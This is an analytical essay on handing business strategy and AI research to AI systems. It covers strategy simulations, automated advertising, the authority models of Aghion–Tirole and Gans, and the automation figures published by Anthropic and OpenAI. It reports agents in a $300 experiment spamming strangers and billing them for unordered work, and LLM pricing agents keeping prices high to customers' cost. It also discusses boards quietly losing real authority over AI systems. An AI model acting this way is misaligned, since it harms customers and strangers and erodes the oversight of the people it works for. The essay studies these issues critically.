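In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested a much wider range of models, 21 proprietary and 13 open-source, on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that many business schools use for teaching. The player divides money between products that earn a profit now and emerging technologies that may replace them. Decisions can't be undone, and their results arrive several rounds later. A player who funds only the old products does well at first but badly by the end.

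This is closer to setting a company's direction than anything a vending machine requires, and every player runs the same company, so the researchers can compare scores directly. The simulation's popularity is a drawback, however, because teachers and students have been writing about exercises like it for years. Such courses usually teach students to invest early in the new technology, and a model could do well because it had already learned that lesson. One way to check would be to secretly change the simulation so that the new technology fails, and see which models adjust in time.

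*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a new simulation, which avoids that problem for now. An agent runs a startup for 500 simulated days by writing programs that query the company's databases, operate its management tools and post on social media. It sees only part of the market, the market keeps changing, and one decision alters the effects of another. If the agent doubles advertising and raises the price in the same week, and sales are flat a month later, the advertising may have worked and the price rise cancelled out the gain, or neither may have had any effect. The agent can find out only by changing one thing at a time, which takes weeks.

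In all these simulations, the designers decided in advance which products exist and how customers respond, so an agent can choose well among the options but can't discover one the designers hadn't thought of. The simulations also leave out employees who ignore instructions. An essay in UNLEASH (2026), a magazine about managing people, argues that a chief executive's work largely begins after a decision is made, because people who weren't present for the decision have to understand it and report back on what happened.

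### Advertising, the part already handed over

One piece of go-to-market work has been largely automatic for years. When the accounting firm advertises on a large social network or search engine, nobody at the firm decides which people see the advert. A simplified account of how the system decides goes like this:

1. The founders state a goal (new subscribers), a budget ($3,000 a month) and the most they will pay for each subscriber. If 5 percent of freelancers quit each month, the average one stays 20 months and pays $300, so they might set the limit at $60. They also supply a few versions of the advert, and their website reports each new subscription back to the system.
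2. Each time somebody opens a page with space for an advert, the network holds an auction that lasts a fraction of a second.
3. For each version of the advert, the system estimates the probability *p* that this particular person will see it and subscribe.
4. It then bids b = λ × v × p, where v is the $60 limit and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the system lowers when money is running out too fast.
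5. It records what happened and adjusts its estimates.

When λ is 1, a person with one chance in 2,000 of subscribing is worth a bid of 3 cents. Someone who has just been reading about tax for the self-employed might have one chance in 250, which would be worth a bid of 24 cents. The system therefore never needs a list of the target audience, because its audience is whoever it wins auctions for.

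The advertising system chooses between versions of an advert by testing them. If one version brings 12 subscribers from 20,000 views and another brings 30, the system shows the second far more often, but still shows the first occasionally in case the early result was luck. It can run thousands of these trials in a week, each costs a few cents, and results usually arrive within days. Luna had only one shop and five months in which to test its decisions. Advertising was probably automated first more because trials are so quick, cheap and numerous than because of any difference in the systems' intelligence.

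The AI controls only the method here, but a method can change the firm's direction without anyone noticing. Suppose the system finds that it can win student subscribers for $30 each, half the limit, which looks like a bargain. If 20 percent of them quit each month, the average student stays five months and pays $75, compared with $300 from a freelancer. The firm is turning into a supplier of cheap software to students, though nobody there decided that it should, and its designers will soon be answering students' complaints. The founders could prevent this by telling the system to value each subscriber by expected payments, provided they notice the problem.

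The reported results also need checking, because an advert gets credit for subscriptions from people who saw it but were about to subscribe anyway. To measure its real effect, the firm has to withhold it from a random group. If 100 people subscribe in the group that could see the advert and 70 in an equally large group that couldn't, the advert produced 30 subscribers, and each cost more than three times what the firm would calculate from the system's count of 100.

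Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wants to automate the remaining work of advertising. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described a service in which a business would state its objective, say what it would pay and connect its bank account, and Meta would produce the adverts, find the customers and measure the results. Meta's tools could already choose audiences, divide a budget and generate variations on an advertiser's text and pictures. Press reports gave the end of 2026 as the target for the full service. Even if Meta meets that target, businesses will still have to supply a product, a price and an objective. Someone other than Meta should also measure the results, because Meta is paid for the advertising.

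### Has anyone let an AI choose its own product and market?

In each of these cases, people chose the purpose, which was nearly always profit. The cases differ in how much else people had decided before the AI started.

| Case | What people had fixed | What the AI chose | Highest level it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | An office shop and its customers | Stock, prices, suppliers | Method, with some freedom over products |
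| Vending-Bench 2 | A vending machine in a simulated market | Stock, prices, suppliers | Method |
| Andon Market | A shop at a given address | Type of shop, goods, prices, staff | Direction, within retail |
| Stockholm café | A café at a given address | Suppliers, staff, special deals | Method |
| Back Bay Battery | The company and its possible technologies | How to divide investment | Direction, from a fixed list |
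| Automated advertising | Product, price, budget, target | Viewers, bids, version of the advert | Method |

Andon Market comes closest to showing that an AI system could set its own go-to-market strategy. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs told its AI agent, Luna, to do whatever it wanted with the lease. But the lease already committed Luna to running a shop for passers-by in a wealthy neighbourhood. With a free choice, Luna might have decided against paying $7,500 a month in rent.

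A company called Bottleneck Labs removed that constraint, according to *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (2026), a second-hand account from Build Fast with AI, a firm that sells AI training. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models a computer, an email address, a way to take card payments and a bank account with $300, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. The models could sell anything to anyone. The experiment was a small-scale version of what Altman promised OpenAI's investors in 2019.

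The seven models earned nothing. They sent 2,797 emails, most of them spam, and billed strangers $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. Running the models cost $2,833, more than the $2,100 they had been given. A person with $300 and no reputation might also have earned nothing, because 72 hours is very little time to win a stranger's trust. No one ran the same test with people, so it can't show that the models chose worse than a human founder would. The invoices are more informative, because most people wouldn't need to be told not to send them.

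Companies already sell agents for this kind of work. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, which it describes as an agent designed to run any company fully autonomously. Pion is so far a research preview with a waiting list, and the best-known business run on the same platform is Luna's. Pancake sells a team of agents for $49 a month, including a "growth" agent that records sales leads. Pancake says its agents pass decisions up to the founder and receive direction through Slack, which is well short of autonomy. Neither company's claims come with an independent measurement of what customers earned. A convincing measurement would need a randomised trial like the one with small-business owners in Kenya, and would have to subtract the agent's running cost from profits. At Andon Market, that cost alone would have used up all the revenue.

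## Handing strategic decisions to an AI system

Andon Labs could put Luna in charge of a shop because it could afford to lose $100,000. A company with thousands of employees can't treat its direction as an experiment, so it would want to know what it stood to gain and lose before letting an AI system decide. It would also have to check whether it had already let the system decide, which is easy to miss.

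### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. People often have formal authority without real authority. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

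Aghion and Tirole's model explains why this can happen even when nobody is lazy. A superior and a subordinate are considering several projects, and at first neither knows what any of them would bring in. Both can investigate. The superior learns the facts with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior knows the facts, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate knows them, she does best to accept his proposal, because at least one of the other projects would be a disaster and she can't tell which. Leaving aside the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

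E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value to her of the best project, and α is the fraction of B she gets on average when the subordinate picks his own favourite.

Suppose the superior is a board and the subordinate is an AI system, with B at $10 million, e at 0.9 and α at 0.8. A board that reads enough to know the facts half the time can expect $5 million + $3.6 million = $8.6 million. A board that reads nothing can expect $7.2 million, so the directors should read to gain the extra $1.4 million. But if the best project were worth only $100,000, reading would gain them $14,000, which might be less than their time is worth. They could sensibly approve the proposal unread, and the system's recommendation would then determine the decision 90 percent of the time instead of 45 percent. A board that treats every proposal this way has given up its real authority, even though it keeps the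 formal authority to refuse.

In this theory, overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates, and an AI system could increase both. A board that holds six four-hour meetings a year can spend two hours on each of 12 proposals. If an AI system drafts 240 proposals, the board has six minutes for each, and the directors would lose real authority without voting to give it up.

The theory's argument about effort fits AI systems less well. Aghion and Tirole argue that a subordinate works harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule him, which is a main reason to give him formal authority. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of a language model, so the case for delegating to it has to rest on better or faster decisions. The meaning of α also changes. An employee may prefer a different project from the owners because he is thinking of his career, while an AI system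 may favour a different one because somebody described the owners' goal badly.

### Control and influence

In Gans's version of Van den Steen's model, the strategist can be a person or an AI system, and each manager has an opinion about the right choice and knows how it must fit the others' choices. The strategist investigates one decision and announces what it would choose. If it has control over that decision, its choice takes effect. If it has only influence, the manager follows the recommendation with probability ρ and otherwise decides alone. When the strategist is right with probability s and the manager with probability m, a decision made under influence is right with probability

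ρ × s + (1 − ρ) × m

Under control, the probability is simply s, so control adds (1 − ρ) × (s − m).

Gans invents figures for two decisions at a manufacturing firm. In planning the supply chain, the AI system is right 90 percent of the time and the manager 80 percent. The manager follows the system's advice 85 percent of the time because the system can support it with plenty of data. With that advice, the manager makes the right decision 88.5 percent of the time, so letting the system decide would add only 1.5 percentage points. In choosing a new market, the system is right 70 percent of the time and the manager 60 percent, but the manager follows the advice only 40 percent of the time. The manager then makes the right decision 64 percent of the time, and letting the system decide would add six points.

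Gans concludes that an AI system needs the least formal control where its analysis is strongest, because people will follow that analysis anyway. Using a longer formula that also counts the value of making decisions fit together, he finds that control over the choice of market is worth much more to an AI strategist than to a human one. He overstates the difference by calculating 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 as 0.16 instead of 0.32. Correcting this error reduces the gap in that part of the formula from 0.30 to 0.14.

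Control also makes a strategy more believable. Van den Steen, whom Gans cites, found that organisations carry out a strategy better when the chief executive sets it than when an outsider does, because staff expect a chief executive to stick to it. An AI adviser is in the outsider's position. If the accounting firm's designer suspects that the founders will ignore a recommendation to sell to freelancers, she won't build the phone app. Gans suggests that an AI strategist could make up for this by explaining its reasoning to every manager at once, which no chief executive can do. But Luna forgot its own policy on lateness, so managers might not all get the same explanation.

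He recommends giving an AI system formal control at first, to overcome people's distrust, and moving it to an advisory role once they trust it. This order seems backwards, because the company would give the system the most power when it had the least evidence that the system deserved it. The recommendation makes sense within the model, where the strategist always wants the organisation to earn as much as possible, but a real system might pursue a wrongly specified goal.

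### The cost of a wrong goal

Suppose a large software company has two launch plans, and the better one is worth $10 million more than the other. A manager picks the better plan 60 percent of the time and an AI system picks it 79 percent of the time. Letting the system decide gains, on average,

$10 million × (0.79 − 0.60) = $1.9 million

These accuracy figures are illustrative and come from the Kickstarter tournament, where the best model scored 79 percent and the best human expert scored 60 percent, according to the lower of two published figures. Neither figure measures how well anyone chooses between one company's launch plans.

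Now suppose the company tells the system to win as many subscribers as possible in the first year. The system chooses to sell lifetime subscriptions for $20, and the company has to serve those customers at a loss for years. If such a mistake costs $20 million and happens with probability *q*, the average gain from delegating is $1.9 million − $20 million × *q*. Delegating therefore loses money on average if *q* is above 9.5 percent.

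This limit depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Delegation stops paying when *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| The manager is right 67% of the time, the other published figure | 6% |
| The plans are hard to tell apart, and the AI system is right only 65% of the time | 2.5% |
| Directors spot half of the wrong goals before the launch | 19% |
| The company can stop a bad launch after losing $5 million | 38% |

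Managers pursue wrong goals too, for instance when their bonuses depend on first-year sales. If a manager would make the same $20 million mistake 5 percent of the time, the company could accept the system making it up to 14.5 percent of the time. But if a $20 million loss would bankrupt the company, it shouldn't decide by averages.

The table suggests that directors should spend more of their limited time on the goal and on ways to stop a launch than on comparing the plans. Even directors who can't tell which plan is better may notice that a goal of "as many subscribers as possible" leaves out profit.

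### Following advice without examining it

A manager who accepts a recommendation without examining it may be showing automation bias, but she may also be making a sensible choice. Suppose the manager and the AI system in the launch example make their mistakes independently. The chance that the system is right and the manager wrong is 0.79 × 0.40, or 31.6 percent, and the chance of the reverse is 0.21 × 0.60, or 12.6 percent. The system is therefore right in about 71 percent of their disagreements. If the manager always followed her own view, the company's accuracy would fall back to 60 percent.

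If she always accepts the system's recommendation, though, the company chooses the better plan 79 percent of the time and her review adds nothing. She is useful only if she can tell good advice from bad. If she accepted all the good recommendations and rejected half of the bad ones, the company would choose the better plan 89.5 percent of the time, more often than if the system had control. Gans's model leaves out this possibility because its managers are just as likely to follow bad advice as good.

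In the debate published by Chatterji and colleagues, James Evans thinks that the usual form of AI advice makes this kind of judgement harder. He says a commercial system produces several perspectives internally but presents only the "best" answer, with a polished defence. In experiments by Evans and his colleagues, people who received a single credible recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true new information from false. They did much better, but felt less confident, when their AI adviser openly leaned towards or against their starting opinion. When they watched two advisers with opposite leanings argue, their judgements improved and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

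Evans therefore proposes that companies show managers a "board of perspectives" instead of one recommendation. At the software company, one adviser would argue for each launch plan, and the manager would have to say which argument failed and why. This seems worth trying, but his experiments asked people to judge whether statements were true or false, and a launch plan can't be judged that way when the manager has to choose. Two advisers built on the same model may also miss the same problem, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did when both were ready to sign the illegal onion contract. And people may prefer an adviser that makes them feel confident, which gives companies that sell AI systems a reason not to offer advisers that disagree.

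### Losing the ability to check

A manager has to know the market to reject bad advice, and she learns much of what she knows by making decisions and seeing the results. Athey, Bryan and Gans model part of this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an employer can leave a decision to an employee or to an AI system. The system's choices match the employer's aims more closely, but an employee who expects the system to decide has little reason to find out what each option would lead to. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the risk to falling asleep at the wheel in an article about the research.

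In the model, a company that needs its manager's effort is more likely to let the manager decide, and may also do better to invest less in making the AI system reliable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system is right 79 percent of the time and an alert manager catches half of its mistakes. The company then gets 89.5 percent of its decisions right. If a better system is right 85 percent of the time but the manager has stopped paying attention, the company gets only 85 percent right. The company would do better with the inattentive manager only if the better system were right more than 89.5 percent of the time.

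A company can keep managers alert without buying a worse system on purpose, which no board is likely to do. It could require a manager to write down her choice and her reasons before she sees the system's. It could also leave some of the smaller decisions entirely to her. If the better option is worth $100,000 more, and she is right 60 percent of the time while the system is right 79 percent of the time, letting her decide costs $19,000 on average, which the company could treat as a training expense.

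Athey and her co-authors model the effort that goes into a single decision. Over many years the problem could get worse, because junior staff who never choose between plans would eventually become the senior staff who are supposed to check the system's choices. The company might not notice for years, since strategic mistakes can be slow to show up in its results.

### Who is legally responsible

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, so they can't appoint an AI system to the board. The law also puts the board in charge of managing the company's business or directing how others manage it. For now, people therefore keep formal authority over the direction of these companies, however good AI systems become at strategy.

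Delaware law also expects directors to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's supreme court held that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting. They had relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not read the merger agreement. Directors who approved an AI system's merger proposal without reading it would be in a similar position.

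Other rules make the threat weaker than this case suggests. The following year, Delaware allowed companies to exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Directors are also protected if they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. The statute describes those experts as persons, so it is doubtful whether a report straight from an AI system would count as expert advice. A finance director's report would be safer to rely on, even if she had used an AI system to write it.

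The natural-person rule therefore meets Chatterji's demand that somebody be accountable, but only formally. The law can hold a director responsible for a decision she doesn't understand. If she has six minutes for each proposal, she can be blamed when a launch fails, but she will have done little to prevent the failure. To preserve the directors' real authority, a company would have to limit how many proposals reach the board or give directors their own staff to examine them.

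### The same adviser for every firm

Csaszar's essay in the strategy debate discusses an objection from the management scholar Jay Barney and his colleagues. They argue that if every firm can buy the same AI system, it becomes a cost of doing business, like electricity, and can't give any of them a lasting advantage.

Csaszar answers that internet access was also becoming common in 1995, yet Amazon and Google built lasting advantages on it because they understood its potential before others did. He expects the same for the firms that first rebuild their decision-making around AI. Lakhani similarly argues that firms will differ in how well they learn to use the technology.

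This answer is consistent with much of Barney's objection. In Csaszar's example, the internet was available to everyone, and the advantage came from the foresight of the people who ran Amazon and Google. If firms later buy their foresight from the same AI system, they will have to differ in something else, such as private data or customers who trust them. Two famous successes are also weak evidence of how the thousands of firms that tried to do the same fared. But Barney's objection isn't a reason to avoid AI, because a firm that refuses to use it when all its rivals do may fall behind.

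Identical advice can also hurt the firms that follow it. Suppose two firms can each enter market A, worth $12 million, or market B, worth $8 million, and will split a market equally if both enter it. If both use the same model and it recommends A because A is larger, they earn $6 million each. Either would have earned $8 million by entering B alone. But if the model accounts for this and recommends B to both, they earn only $4 million each.

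The same recommendation can't be right for both firms. If the model can't tell them apart, the best it can do without favouring one is to choose at random for each. A firm that expects its rival to enter A with probability *p* can expect to earn 12 − 6*p* from A and 4 + 4*p* from B, in millions of dollars. These are equal when *p* is 0.8. If the model sends each firm to A with that probability, each earns $7.2 million on average and neither can do better by ignoring the advice. But few boards would accept a strategy chosen at random. It would be more practical for each firm to tell the model about its strengths, but this only helps if the model takes them into account, and the Esade experiments on "trendslop" suggest that models often don't.

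Evans reports a related effect in science. Researchers who adopted AI tools received 160 percent more citations, but as a group they studied a narrower range of questions as they moved towards established fields with plenty of data. AI could likewise help each company that uses it while making the industry less varied, although companies have a stronger reason than scientists to avoid crowded areas, because they have to share the customers.

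### Pricing agents that keep prices high

In market A, two firms with the same adviser did worse than firms that chose differently. But when firms are setting prices, thinking alike can help them and harm their customers.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent received its own costs and data from up to 100 past rounds, including both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It could leave notes for itself, but it couldn't communicate with the other agent and wasn't told that its rival was a machine. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating.

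The researchers' demand formula gives the profits at stake. With a cost of $1 per unit, they come to roughly this in each round:

| What the firms do | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $1.47 | $22 each |
| Both charge what a single owner of the two firms would | $1.93 | $34 each |
| One stays at $1.93 and the other undercuts it | $1.66 | $41 for the firm that undercuts, $20 for its rival |

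A firm that thinks only about the next round should cut its price from $1.93 to $1.66 and gain $7. But if the rival then goes back to competing, both end up at $1.47, and the firm that made the cut loses $12 in every later round. The threat of that response can keep both prices high without any agreement.

The agents, which ran on GPT-4, quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on those prices. One version repeated that profit was what mattered, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Over 21 runs with each version, the first led to clearly higher prices and profits close to the highest possible. According to the latest revision of the paper, from August 2026, the findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

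To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Since only the notes had changed, this is good evidence that reasoning about avoiding price wars contributes to the result. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. People can reason the same way. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut their rivals and earned less.

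Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harder test, in which two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Most simple learning programs end up pricing near cost in this market, though pairs that learn only from their own profits can take between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to do so. Language-model agents that saw the full price history and named one price each round still kept prices high. But agents that saw only a summary and set probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they played each other.

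A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what was keeping prices high. The same finding suggests that firms or regulators could reduce the problem by changing what an agent sees and how often it acts. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices but generally lets each of them charge a high price independently, and these agents never made an agreement. Companies still shouldn't expect to be excused because software set the price. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department, said in 2026.

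Competitors can coordinate on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply and divided the market between them. Deciding which products to leave to a rival is a go-to-market choice, so this result is closer to strategy than the pricing experiments. Gans expects fiercer competition when a firm led by an AI system faces one led by people, partly because the two would be less able to coordinate without an explicit agreement. These experiments matched programs only against other programs, so they don't test his prediction.

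### How much companies hand over

Pricing is also where companies have gone furthest in practice. A 2026 study by Adams and others, cited by Fish and colleagues, found that the share of pricing jobs related to AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010. Firms that adopted AI pricing also increased their markups faster than others, though they may have differed in other ways too. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods.

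In most of these cases, a company delegates the method. It chooses what to sell and lets software look for a profitable price, often within limits. One widely used tool for Amazon sellers lets them set a minimum and maximum price. Bichler and colleagues describe newer designs in which an AI agent with access to a shop's catalogue, stock and advertising prepares price changes for a person to approve. This roughly follows Csaszar's advice to use AI where results are quick and easy to check, and keep people in charge where the stakes are high and the feedback is weak. But the pricing experiments show a limit to that advice, because a firm can get quick and accurate feedback about its profits without learning that its customers are paying too much.

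Adoption figures can't show who has real authority. A company that reports "human approval" of every price change may have an employee who studies each one, or one who approves 400 a day with little review. The approval records would be more informative. If an AI system is wrong 21 percent of the time and its reviewers catch half of the mistakes, they should reject about one proposal in ten, and the chance of their approving 60 in a row is less than one in 500. A board that finds such a run in its minutes should suspect that the system has been making the decisions.

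## What it would mean for AI to lead its own development

At an AI company, the proposals that managers approve include research plans, some of them for the model that will replace the current one. The companies have begun to publish figures on how much of this research AI does. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". Eleven days later, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, the work of designing, training and testing its models. The two companies described rather similar arrangements, although a leader normally has much more power than an intern.

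### Problems, methods and standards

A research project needs a problem, a method and a standard, which is the test a result must pass before anyone builds on it. For an AI company, the problem might be how to get its next model to make fewer false statements. The method might be to clean up the training text, or to reward the model for admitting uncertainty. The standard might be the number of false statements in the model's answers to 1,000 questions.

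A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would get a perfect score on that test. If someone adds a requirement to answer at least 900 of the questions, a different model will win, and the company will build on different research. Whoever writes the standard therefore has a large influence on the direction of development, even if someone else chose the problem.

An AI system leads a project if its output determines the problem and the standard as well as the method. It leads its own development if it leads the projects that determine what its successor will be like, including what the successor learns from and when it is good enough to release. Of the four levels of decision, such a system controls direction and method, though people may still control purpose.

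One way to apply the definition is to imagine replacing one of the parties. If Anthropic swapped Claude for another company's model and the same projects went ahead with the same tests, Claude was not leading them. Likewise, if Anthropic replaced its research managers and the list of projects stayed the same, the managers were not leading.

| Case | Who chooses the problem | Who chooses the method | Who chooses the standard |
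|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | People | People and AI | People |
| AI designs every experiment on a problem that people chose and scored | People | AI | People |
| AI proposes the research agenda and people approve it unread | AI | AI | AI |

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. This figure counts lines equally whether an engineer told Claude exactly what each function should calculate, leaving it only the execution, or asked for a faster way to load training data, leaving it to choose the method. Claude could therefore have written that share even if people made every decision above execution.

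In Anthropic's safety project, published in April 2026, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, AI agents designed every experiment. They controlled only the method, so they did not lead the project in the sense defined here.

If managers approve an AI system's agenda without reading it, they keep formal authority but the system has real authority. The system then leads, even if it can't run a single experiment and people do all the coding and testing at its suggestion. An AI system can also work autonomously without leading. For example, a company could order a system to build a successor that is better at mathematics and specify the test, and the system could then do all the work alone. That would come close to what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, but people would have chosen the direction.

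### What Anthropic's index counts

The 26 percent comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates pieces of research work on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for "automation level". Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describe the levels that matter most here:

| Level | Division of work |
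|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI is involved |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of the work under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI identifies a problem, decides what work it requires, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use, with no person involved |

Claude operated at the "leads" level (AL4) in less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and in 26 percent by August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude was collaborating under close direction (AL3) in roughly two-thirds of it. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

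A high-level prompt might be "find out why this model is bad at arithmetic and fix it". Claude controls most of the method in this 26 percent of the work, which is a large change in six months. But the person who wrote the prompt chose the problem, and the supervisor can still refuse the result, so Claude doesn't choose what Anthropic researches.

The scale also has no level for an agenda that a person approves without reading. AL5 combines two changes that could happen separately: AI picks the problem, and no person is involved. If an AI system picked every problem and a manager approved each one with a click, a person would still be involved, so Anthropic could truthfully report that none of its work was at AL5 even though the system was setting the company's direction.

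Anthropic's own models rated the work from Slack messages and other company records. A model could overrate the AI's role because an engineer's message was enthusiastic, or miss corrections the engineer didn't mention. But if Anthropic rated both months the same way, such mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the rise. A rater that often mistook collaborating for leading would have classed far more than 1 percent of the work as AI-led in February, when nearly all of it was below AL4.

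The rater could still have become less accurate as more tasks moved close to the border between AL3 and AL4. Staff may also have started writing about Claude differently. Anthropic could test this by asking outside researchers to rate a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

The percentage also depends on how much each task counts. If Claude led 26 of 100 tasks, but those tasks took one hour each and the others took eight, it led only about 4 percent of the hours. A short task can also matter more than a long one. For example, choosing which of two designs gets the next large training run may take only an afternoon.

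In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may have nearly automated it by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, its average between February and August, it will reach 50 percent in February 2027 and 90 percent near the end of 2027. If it follows an S-curve, as the spread of a new technology often does, a projection from the February and August figures reaches 50 percent in October 2026 and 90 percent by about February 2027.

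Even 100 percent at AL4 would mean only that AI does everything after a person writes the prompt. Predicting when AI will choose the prompts requires data on who chooses them now, which extrapolating the 26 percent doesn't provide.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, OpenAI reached this goal in the month it had targeted a year earlier. It also said that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

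The intern therefore works at the levels of execution and method, much as Claude does at AL4. The definitions differ mainly in that OpenAI's tasks are "well-defined", whereas Anthropic requires only a high-level prompt. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That researcher would also work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet the target while still choosing the direction itself.

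Some of OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that a person in the research organisation worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a day on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends a day making a discovery.

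OpenAI also used a classification by Epoch AI to sort what its coding agents write into deciding what to work on, designing a study, building the code and data, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. The agents wrote more in every category between January and August, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. Some teams that hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments now see fewer visitors, and one team has stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

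This fits OpenAI's account of who sets the priorities, but the share of text is a poor measure of control because a plan is much shorter than the work needed to carry it out. If an agent writes a 300-word plan and other agents write 300,000 words of code to implement it, the plan makes up about 0.1% of the text but determines all the rest. The classification also covers only coding agents, so it would miss a manager who got the idea for a project from an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

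Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify successes and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Anthropic has a similar figure with a stricter definition of success. For the most open-ended requests to Claude, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections, though another copy of Claude made that judgement. Many of OpenAI's successes might have counted as failures under this rule, so the two figures can't be used to tell which company has the more independent AI researcher. Neither figure covers who thought the task was worth doing.

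### Choosing a better next step

Anthropic uses the term "research taste" for what its people still do better than Claude, including picking worthwhile problems, judging whether a finding is reliable and knowing when to abandon an approach. In June 2026 it published a test of how well Claude recognises a dead end.

1. Anthropic collected real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended investigations, such as why a training run kept crashing.
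2. In each session it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. There were 129 of these moments.
3. It showed various Claude models only the work done before the detour and asked what they would do next.
4. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

The judge preferred the step suggested by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51 percent of cases. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent.

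These percentages don't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are always four possible steps, one good and three equally bad, and the researcher in every selected case took a bad one. An adviser that picks a step at random will find the good one a quarter of the time. Otherwise its suggestion is as bad as the researcher's. If the judge settles ties by tossing a coin, it will prefer the random adviser in

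0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5 percent

of cases. Real suggestions vary much more than this, and a random one would usually be worse than an expert's detour, so Claude's 64 percent probably reflects real skill. But anyone looks better when the comparison covers only a rival's mistakes.

Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time, which also makes it less likely that the judge favours anything written by Claude.

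Together, the two samples allow a rough estimate of what would happen if the model made every choice. If a fraction *d* of all moments are detours and the rest are strong moves, the judge would prefer the model's step in

0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

of all cases. If one moment in ten is a detour, that comes to about 24 percent. The model would come out ahead overall only if researchers were taking detours at more than two-thirds of the moments. The formula leaves out moments when the researcher's move was merely adequate, where the model might do better than 20 percent.

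The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence than either number alone, since the models were tested on the same 129 moments. If they were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in thirty. A company could benefit from such a model long before the model outperformed its researchers overall. The model could show a researcher an alternative at each step and let her decide, which would help if she can recognise a detour once it is pointed out.

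The judge knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led to a longer one. To find out, Anthropic could copy a session at the moment of choice, follow the researcher's choice in one copy and the model's suggestion in another, and compare how long each took to find the answer.

The researcher had also already decided what to investigate in all these sessions, so the test measures judgement about method. A model might be excellent at finding out why a training run crashes but unable to judge whether the company should be doing that run.

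### When people write the scoring rule

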